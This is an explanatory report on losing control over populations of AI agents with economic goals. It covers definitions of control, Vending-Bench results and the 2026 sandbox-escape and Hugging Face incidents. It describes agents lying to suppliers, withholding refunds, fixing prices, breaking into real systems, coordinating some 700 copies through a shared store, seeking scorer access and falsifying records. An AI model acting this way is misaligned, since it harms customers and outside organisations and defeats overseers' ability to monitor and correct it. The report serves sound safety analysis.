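# Uncontrolled populations of AI agents with economic goals, and whether controls hold when open-weight models match the frontier

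## What does it mean to lose control of a population of AI agents?

Loss of control over AI means that no person or institution can reliably notice, correct or stop what AI systems are doing. Older discussions mostly concerned a single machine far more intelligent than its makers. The phrase reached a wider public in the summer of 2026, after models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other companies' computers (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). By then people also worried about groups of ordinary AI agents. Anyone with a credit card could start a hundred AI programs, tell them to earn money and leave them running, and some capable models could run on hardware that no AI company supervised.

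### Models, harnesses and operators

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To act, it needs a second piece of software, the harness, which supplies its instructions, stores its notes and passes its requests to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. The harness then feeds the results back to the model and prompts it for the next step. An AI agent is a model in a harness that can go through many such cycles without a person approving each one. Moving an agent to a new computer therefore means moving both the model and the harness. In a 2026 test by the research group Palisade, described in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the models that managed to copy themselves to another machine copied both their weights and their harness.

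The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent, pays for it and is responsible for what it does. The operator is often someone other than the developer who trained the model. For example, a shopkeeper can operate an agent that uses OpenAI's model and a rented server.

How much a developer can do about a misbehaving agent depends on where the model runs. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises, so the developer can filter requests, keep records or close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on private hardware, and the developer sees none of this. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines while dealing with a break-in. InfoQ (2026) reported that security professionals applauded this because a closed service's filters can block requests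 to process records of an attack. Avoiding those filters is just as useful to people who want to do harm.

Agents form a population when something ties their behaviour together. Shared weights do this because a flaw in a model is present in every agent that runs it. Shared communication channels do it too. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the task. It added instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them, according to passages reproduced in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). Markets tie agents together more loosely. Two agents that both sell second-hand phones can push each other's prices down even if they never exchange a message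 and run different models for different owners.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes hundreds of agents in the most prominent incident of 2026, and Krebs on Security (2026) reported an attack that put an agent program on thousands of computers. Each number covers a single event. Agents would be hard to count worldwide, because no developer has a record of an agent that runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

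### What control consists of

Much of the literature on loss of control never defines control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to "set and get goals", which means choosing goals that are plausibly achievable but not bound to come about anyway, and then achieving them reliably. They give four requirements for control. First, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. Second, there must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Third, the loop needs enough capacity, including strength, speed and reach, to cope with whatever gets in the way, a property known in cybernetics as requisite variety. Fourth, the goals of the system's parts must broadly fit the overall goal without conflicting with one another.

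Controlling AI agents means setting their goals, noticing when they deviate, correcting them and stopping them. This becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Suppose an operator runs forty agents that each take one action a minute, or 2,400 actions an hour in total. If checking an action takes thirty seconds, one person can check 120 an hour, or 5 percent. The operator can still intervene, but doesn't see most of what the agents do.

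Chin and colleagues also argue that control comes in levels and is always held by a particular party. For example, if agents flood a marketplace with fake reviews and their operator is pleased with the resulting sales, the operator is in control of them but the company running the marketplace is not.

Chin and colleagues define loss of control in terms of people getting what they want, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and without any AI being especially intelligent. The definition is broad enough that it would seem to cover a firm put out of business by a flood, and they accept that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time.

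Other definitions are narrower. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, follow the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in defining loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This definition suits closed models. The developer of an open-weight model cannot steer a downloaded copy even when the copy's operator has it fully under control, so for open-weight models the operator is the better reference point. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, require both that the system is outside effective control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. An agent that misbehaves for an afternoon before its operator shuts it down would not meet that definition.

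### Unwatched, unstoppable and ownerless agents

An operator might set thirty agents to resell concert tickets and then stop reading their reports. If the agents began to open accounts under invented names, the operator could stop them in a minute by closing the account that pays for the model, but would not know there was anything to stop. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, the sensing part of the loop would have failed while the rest was intact. The attack that Krebs on Security described came close to this. Hidden instructions tricked an AI coding assistant called Cline, and as a result the agent program OpenClaw was installed on thousands of systems, with full access to the machine and without the owners' consent. The owners could presumably have deleted it, but they had no reason to look for it.

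An operator can also lose the ability to intervene while still seeing everything the agents do. For example, the ticket agents might spend their earnings on servers in several countries, under accounts whose passwords only they hold. The operator could still read their listings every morning but could not shut them down. Any remedy would have to come from the hosting companies.

Agents can also outlast their operator. For example, a small company might pay a year's hosting in advance for the agents that run its online shop, then go bankrupt without anyone cancelling the job. The agents would go on buying and selling until the money ran out. If the shop earned more than it cost to run, they could continue for longer, which would bring them close to what Qu and co-authors call self-sovereign agents. Nobody would be left to set or change their goal, but the hosting company could still stop them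 as long as it could identify them and switch off the server. Ownerless agents are therefore not necessarily uncontrolled, although nobody has the job of deciding whether to stop them.

The difference matters for policy because better alarms would help the inattentive ticket seller but not the one who already sees the problem. It also doesn't match the distinction between passive and active loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report uses and Uuk and colleagues summarise. Loss of control is passive when people hand decisions over until oversight becomes impractical, and active when AI systems work around oversight. Both unwatched and ownerless agents can get out of control without working around oversight.

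### What had happened by October 2026

After the incidents of 2026, people used the term "rogue AI" loosely. Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separated four things it was used to mean. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computer, which human criminals do every day. Breaking out is leaving an environment meant to contain the agent. In a full escape, the model would run on computers beyond its developer's reach and stay there. In insider infiltration, AI systems working inside an organisation would subvert it. Writing on 9 October, Sourbut said that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, and called full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

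In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Agents had broken out before. 80,000 Hours reported that in May METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions. In one, an Anthropic model built a multi-step exploit to get from a restricted environment onto the open internet.

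An agent can act outside the intended scope of a test without escaping its sandbox, the sealed-off computer on which it runs. Scientific American reported that AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the agents never left their sandboxes. Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the seven models tested, took 17 of those actions.

Experts disagree about whether "rogue" is the right word. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent did what it was asked to do and cheated along the way. Schneier, after reading the prompt AISI had used, thought the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. Kapoor and Narayanan report that security practitioners largely blame the companies for skipping basic precautions, while AI safety researchers largely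 see a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not pursue the aims their makers intended. The disagreement matters less for control than it might seem, because nobody can correct an unwatched agent until someone notices what it is doing, whether it is exploiting a loophole or pursuing plans of its own.

The idea of full escape grew out of work on autonomous replication, a model's ability to create and maintain copies of itself. It rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 thesis that some subgoals, such as continuing to exist, help with almost any final goal, so very different systems may come to pursue them. After dialogue systems such as ChatGPT appeared, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* of systems that act in the world without people checking their actions first. A 2023 analysis by Hjalmar Wijk, on which Uuk and colleagues draw, helped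 to split replication into two steps. A model first steals its own weights and copies them to an outside server (exfiltration), then copes with its new surroundings (adaptation).

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* offered another way to sort the dangers, by whether copies of a model end up running without the safety measures the developer relies on. Such a "rogue deployment" can run inside the developer's own data centre. Wiblin (2026) described how, in 2026, METR had a tester spend three weeks inside Anthropic imagining being an evil Claude and working out how to start a rogue deployment.

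Open-weight models remove exfiltration as an obstacle, because their weights are free to download. The remaining obstacle is adaptation, which means finding a machine, paying for it and keeping the agent running.

### How good the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues' review, which appeared in October 2026, asks how well the experiments of recent years support the fear. They went through published accounts of how control might be lost and extracted eight properties on which these accounts depend:

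- agency
- autonomous replication
- persuasion
- self-preservation
- strategic deception
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances)
- reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way training scores its behaviour)
- goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training)

They then selected 19 empirical studies. Some bear on several properties, so there were 25 pairings of a study with a property. Three authors independently rated each pairing on whether the study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, mostly cautious ratings made it weak evidence, for or against, and mostly good ratings made it strong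 evidence.

Six properties were rated "weakly plausible". Situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible", and replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it conflicted. Only one study received a strong rating, and it was evidence against situational awareness. Loss of control was rated "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

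No study rated well for realism, and this shows most clearly how far the observed behaviours are from the full scenario. One experiment on self-preservation put 16 models into a crisis in which a harmful act was the only way to preserve the model's goal, so the models may just have been solving the puzzle they were given. Neither replication study showed a model that kept copying itself without human help while also finding resources and avoiding detection. Uuk and colleagues concede that better evidence on the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get, because no responsible researcher would run a realistic test.

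The review was also out of date when it was published. Its search for studies ended in August 2025 and it covers no models from after mid-2025, so its ratings do not reflect the incidents of 2026. Those incidents provide some of the missing realism, because the agents acted on real systems without being told to. However, they happened during tests of hacking skill, and none involved the sustained independent operation that full escape would require.

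Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight properties into one estimate, on the ground that no validated model says how they combine. Huang and colleagues do combine theirs. They score a model from 0 upwards on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiply the three:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with illustrative scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.064 overall, the same as a model with 0.4 on each. So a very capable model ranks no higher than a middling one if monitors nearly always catch it. Across 13 models, the score correlated strongly (r = 0.84) with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases, where failure meant completing a harmful objective without the monitor noticing. The correlation fell to 0.57 for individual models in individual scenarios. Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the same ingredients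 that the score measures, so the result is better evidence that the tests agree with each other than that they predict events outside the laboratory. They call loss of control a failure that "has not yet fully materialised".

Neither study covers inattentive operators in much depth. Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss of control, and all eight of their properties describe a single system, so none measures what many agents do together. The formula of Huang and colleagues treats evasion as a skill of the model, but thirty ticket-selling agents can be out of control without that skill if their operator has stopped reading the reports.

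## Why would an agent told to make money do things nobody wanted?

An operator who tells an agent to make money usually also wants customers to get what they paid for and nobody to end up in court. Operators rarely write this down, because a human employee would take it for granted. AI researchers use the term "goal misspecification" for the gap between what an instruction rewards and what its author wants. The argument for expecting trouble from money-making agents starts with this gap.

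### From a short instruction to an unwanted act

Suppose an agent runs an online shop that sells refurbished phones, and its operator tells it only to maximise the shop's bank balance. The agent can raise the balance by finding a cheaper supplier or by describing worn batteries as new. Under that instruction, the only difference that matters between these plans is how much money they bring in. The operator could forbid the second plan, but would have to think of it, and every other trick like it, in advance.

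A more capable agent finds more of the tricks its operator did not think of. Suppose one possible plan in a hundred is both harmful and more profitable than any honest plan. An agent that considers ten plans at random has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one such plan (1 − 0.99^10). An agent that considers 300 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300). The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out that a more capable agent may also be better at finding honest plans and at working out what its operator meant.

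It also matters whether the goal has an end. An agent told to sell 200 phones is finished once it has sold them, but one told to make as much money as possible never finishes, because $10,001 is better than $10,000. It therefore has a reason to keep looking for new plans after it runs out of easy honest ones. A fixed target would help, although an agent that took the target literally might still cut corners to be sure of reaching it.

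The last step is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Money, access to accounts and staying switched on are useful to an agent whether its goal is to sell phones or to cure a disease. But the thesis only concerns what would be useful, and an agent running a small shop might gain too little from extra power to justify the effort of acquiring it.

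### What a penalty changes

Say the phone shop earns $1,000 a month if the agent describes the batteries honestly and $1,600 if it lies about them. With no penalty, an agent that counts only the balance will lie. Now suppose that a regulator notices the lie with probability p and fines the shop $5,000. On average, lying is then worth

1,600 − 5,000p

dollars a month, which beats $1,000 only if p is below 12 percent. At 20 percent, lying is worth $600 and the agent stays honest.

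The penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid detection. If it could spend $100 to cut the chance of detection from 20 percent to 5 percent, lying would be worth 1,600 − 100 − 250 = $1,250, and the agent would go back to lying.

An agent also can't lose money it doesn't have. If the operator has disappeared and the shop's account never holds more than $2,000, a $5,000 fine costs at most $2,000, and lying pays as long as p is below 30 percent. A fine that arrives after the operator has measured the balance costs the agent nothing.

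These sums do not include the customers' losses. An agent that refuses to lie to customers makes the same choice at every value of p, which is one reason to train such limits into a model as well as threatening penalties.

The same arithmetic gives the agent a financial reason to stay switched on. If the operator plans to close the shop in June, the agent stands to lose six months of honest trade, or $6,000. An agent that counted only the year-end balance would therefore gain by spending less than $6,000 to prevent the closure, even if it placed no value on its own survival.

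### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests how models behave when told to make money by having them run simulated vending machines. At first the main problem was incompetence. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. Petersson also argued that the test is relevant to safety because many scenarios about dangerous AI require the system to acquire capital.

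In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. The run ends if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be judged "solely" on its bank account balance at the end of the year. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

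In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended the solo year with an average of $8,017, well ahead of Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Claude agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It also told a supplier that other distributors had quoted much lower prices, but Inc. reported that Andon Labs considered these quotes entirely made up. In the Arena, it formed a cartel with a rival by agreeing on the price of bottled water, as Futurism also reported.

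In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the solo record to an average of $11,182 over five runs. Both TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) report this figure as a result from the competitive game, Arena, which Opus 5 did not win. TechFeed gives the Arena balances as about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

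The Arena agents repeatedly made truces and broke them. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes one in which all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic reported that across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts are an odd measure of misconduct where the truce was a price floor, because making the agreement was the more serious offence and customers gain when somebody breaks it. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar schemes.

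Refunds come closest to the phone shop example. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) because there was no clear penalty. This is the phone shop's calculation with p set to zero. Sol faced no clearer penalty, but it refunded $655, or about $109 a run, and still won. So not every model makes this calculation, and Opus 5 gained little by making it.

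### Did the prompts ask for it?

One fair objection is that Andon Labs's instructions invited this behavior. A model judged solely on its bank balance might reasonably treat the exercise as a game in which any tactic is allowed. In the Arena, the agents were also threatened. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, quotes the prompt for a run with Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company told the agents that only the most profitable would continue operating and that the others "will be shut down". In the July game, the agents could write to a management address, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

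These conditions make the results a poor guide to how models behave under careful instructions. They weaken the argument less, because it concerns careless operators, and many people could write a prompt as blunt as Andon Labs' without meaning to permit fraud.

Models also respond very differently to the same prompt. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, September 2026) counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The table combines solo balances with the conduct Andon Labs reported across solo and Arena runs.

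| Model | Average solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

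The model that made the most money never lied. A stronger optimiser is therefore not necessarily more ruthless, at least in a business where honest trade pays this well. Individual lies could still be profitable. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda and had failed to negotiate the price down to $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the fake price.

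Better instructions seem to help. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests AI models that manage other AI models, a plain instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested, according to TechRepublic.

Circumstances can also put pressure on an agent, whatever its prompt. In *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), agents ran simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Financial losses could change which tools the agents chose and how often they used them, and the tools that offered a way out of financial trouble were often harmful, such as dark web services. The experiment tested which of the available tools a failing agent would use, and choosing an available tool is easier than finding a criminal opportunity unaided.

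### Vending machines in real offices

Andon Labs' real vending machines had nearly the opposite problem. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in June 2025, the two companies put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. They told the model to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the prompt quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*. By the time of Andon Labs' *Safety Report* in August 2025, its seven machines had combined sales of more than $14,000, but no agent had made a meaningful profit.

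The agents were too eager to please. One sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar. When the agents said false things, it was almost always to satisfy a customer. An agent running on GPT-5 described in detail a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and kept up the story when an employee challenged it.

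Andon Labs looked for power-seeking and found only behavior that a business would need, such as attempts to enter new markets. It saw no agent collect sensitive information about customers or resist maintenance or shutdown. This is some evidence against a strong reading of instrumental convergence, but the agents were hardly a fair test of it. An agent that sells a car for a dollar is not pursuing profit hard enough to discover that power would help. Andon Labs' staff also monitored nearly every customer interaction, and many customers worked at AI companies and tried to trick the agents for fun.

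In December 2026, agents running on stronger models started 15 real online businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Every business lost money, between $18 and $503. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reported that the agents had to offer easy refunds and could not contact strangers to find customers. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing. The businesses ran for only 77 hours, but the results suggest that a high balance in a simulation is weak evidence that a model can earn money outside one.

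### When a model takes the world for a simulation

Retail Systems noted that the models in the July Arena knew they were in a simulation. Cheating simulated customers may not show that a model would cheat real ones, just as robbing a bank in a video game does not show that a person would rob a real one.

Suspecting a test can also make a model more cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth. A model's behaviour when it suspects a test is weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

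The video game comparison works only if models can tell a game from reality. In incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models either could not tell the difference or did not let it change what they did. An outside company had built hacking exercises to test the models and told them they had no internet access. But a configuration error had left them connected, and in four incidents, each involving a different model, Claude got into real organisations' systems. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

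In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. It later concluded that it had put too much trust in what the models wrote. The new assessment found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and that they carried on even when this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness.

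Claude Mythos 5 was the worst case. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

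Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Mythos 5 did look for money at one point, to pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service and continued the exercise. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, since the model sought money only while its next step required it.

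The models had also been told to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own products, although it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. The incidents matter for an agent with an economic goal because persistence and a convenient reading of the evidence were enough to cause harm to outsiders.

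### What training changes

Developers train models to refuse some actions and to consider other people's interests, so a model may follow constraints that a careless operator left out of the prompt. If this training worked perfectly, "make money" would be a safe instruction.

Alignment training works to some extent. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. It is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

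Progress on Vending-Bench has been uneven. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported fewer cartels than with earlier Claude models and no deceptive tactics. Weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model as a step back. Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and justified it, although Anthropic says the model had previously called the practice unethical. Opus 5.5 then stopped colluding but still lied to suppliers. OpenAI's models became less honest, going from the honest GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to a supplier. Training seems to remove some kinds of misconduct without reliably removing the rest.

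Operators would have a reason to prefer less scrupulous models if honesty reduced earnings, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Andon Labs, however, explains Opus 4.8's result without reference to honesty. At its highest setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as its predecessor, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often and probably forgot more. Astra's record balance is also evidence against the idea that honesty reduces earnings.

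All these restraints depend on training that users of an open-weight model can partly undo. Hollbeck and colleagues repeated their experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models, including two that were "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their trained refusals. Open-weight models are also good enough at business for this to matter. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face ran on its own machines after its break-in, averaged $8,314 on Vending-Bench 2, slightly more than Opus 4.6 made in the year it fixed the price of water.

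## What changes when there are many agents instead of one?

Andon Labs' tests put only a few agents in a market at once, but agents are easy to copy. An operator with one agent that sells phones can start a thousand more by paying for more computing. A large group can do things and fail in ways that a single agent can't. OpenAI found this out by accident in July 2026, during a set of tests that it had meant to keep separate.

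### What numbers add

The simplest gain is division of labour. In the phone business, one agent can look for suppliers while another answers customers, and neither has to hold the other's work in its limited memory. A project can also outlast the agents working on it, because an agent that has nearly spent its budget can pass its notes to a new one.

Agents can also share what they discover. Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance each day of finding a supplier that sells at half price. Alone, it would take about 1,000 days on average. If 700 agents search independently, there is about a 50 percent chance each day that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.999^700), so the average wait falls to about two days. If they can exchange messages, all 700 can learn about the supplier. The same arithmetic applies to finding a stolen password. But copies of one model tend to look in the same places,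 so the real gain would be smaller.

That similarity is a bigger problem when the agents make mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 percent chance per day of misreading a tax rule. If the mistakes are independent, about ten agents get it wrong on a typical day, and almost never more than 25. If the mistake comes from a flaw in a model they all share, there might be 99 days without errors and then one day when all 1,000 agents make the same one. The average is still ten a day, but an accountant who can correct 25 errors a day could keep up only with the independent ones. Having a second agent check the first also helps much less if both have the same flaw.

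Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call these correlated failures. They expect such failures because leading models are so expensive to train that a few may power most agents, and they suggest running agents on a variety of models as one remedy. Errors can also spread from one agent to another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if every affected agent passes the instructions to one new agent per round, the number of affected agents doubles each round and grows from one to about a million in 20 rounds.

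People's capacity to read what agents do doesn't grow with the number of agents. The outside investigators of the July incident received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than thirty years of full-time work.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

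Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of agents into three types, according to whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but their actions don't fit together. Two agents running the same phone shop might each order 200 replacement screens because neither knows about the other's order. Hammond and colleagues tested one model trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, with another trained to pull over to the left, as in India. Either rule would work if everyone followed it, but the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating.

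Conflict happens when agents have partly different goals and end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Overfishing is a standard example. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Starting with a full lake, five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month forever. An agent that takes 15 gains 5 tonnes now and leaves 10 fewer for next month, but its share of that loss is only 2. If all five reason this way, they empty the lake in the second month. Hammond and colleagues cite tests of 15 language models on problems of this kind, in which even the most advanced models used up the shared resource in nearly half of cases.

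Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. In a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28 percent in markets with two stations and by 9 percent across all markets with any competition. An algorithm can learn that colluding raises profits, so the stations' owners did not need to tell it to collude. The agents in Vending-Bench that fixed prices did so more openly, by email.

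Better alignment between each agent and its owner would not necessarily prevent conflict or collusion. For example, the owner of a fishing agent may be pleased with the extra 5 tonnes its agent catches.

### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of a large group of agents acting together. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist wrote it after OpenAI invited them to investigate the July incident. It covers the attack itself, while OpenAI's own technical report also describes what came before.

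The trouble started in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't reach. OpenAI's agents could all install software from a shared store called Artifactory, and this one left a note there asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents the credentials they used to do this, so they did not have to break in.

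OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents that were using the store to exchange messages, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator access. It blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

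The test was ExploitGym, a hacking exam. Each agent gets a program with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to extract a hidden piece of data, the "flag". ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not give access to the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, concluded that the task was one of the impossible ones. It had noticed that it could create folders in a store that other agents also used, so it asked for help in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran the same unreleased research model, which OpenAI's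 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran Sol.

Nobody put an agent in charge, but one began to manage the others. It arrived about ten hours after the board began, with the same task as an older agent, PHASEONE10841, and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and left it to continue the work. The new agent saw "too many duplicate efforts" on the board and started to give other agents separate jobs. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received a job that traced back to the new agent. It seems to have become a manager because it had the notes and the time to use them.

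The agents also invented rules for working together. They claimed ownership of shared tools, announced holds and vetoes, and set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. These rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but waited only about 40 seconds.

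On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private files. After a second agent reproduced this, hundreds more stopped their other work and joined in, and the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. By the afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and several had begun to coordinate the others. About 700 agents took part in all. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

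At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut these agents down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

OpenAI did not notice the attack until 19 July, and then only because other agents set off an alarm. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents in a separate test found keys that the first group had left in a shared cache and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Hugging Face's security team had to mount an emergency response, but neither the company's systems nor its customers suffered major damage.

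### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they could have gotten one without attacking anyone. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit calculated flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to examine their records and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a check, so a calculated flag would have earned full marks.

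The attack grew out of a mistake shared by hundreds of agents, nearly all copies of one model, which looked for ways around an obstacle that didn't exist. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of material showing how the scorer worked. An AI analyst classified 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. Some agents also falsified parts of their own records, mainly to fool the scorer.

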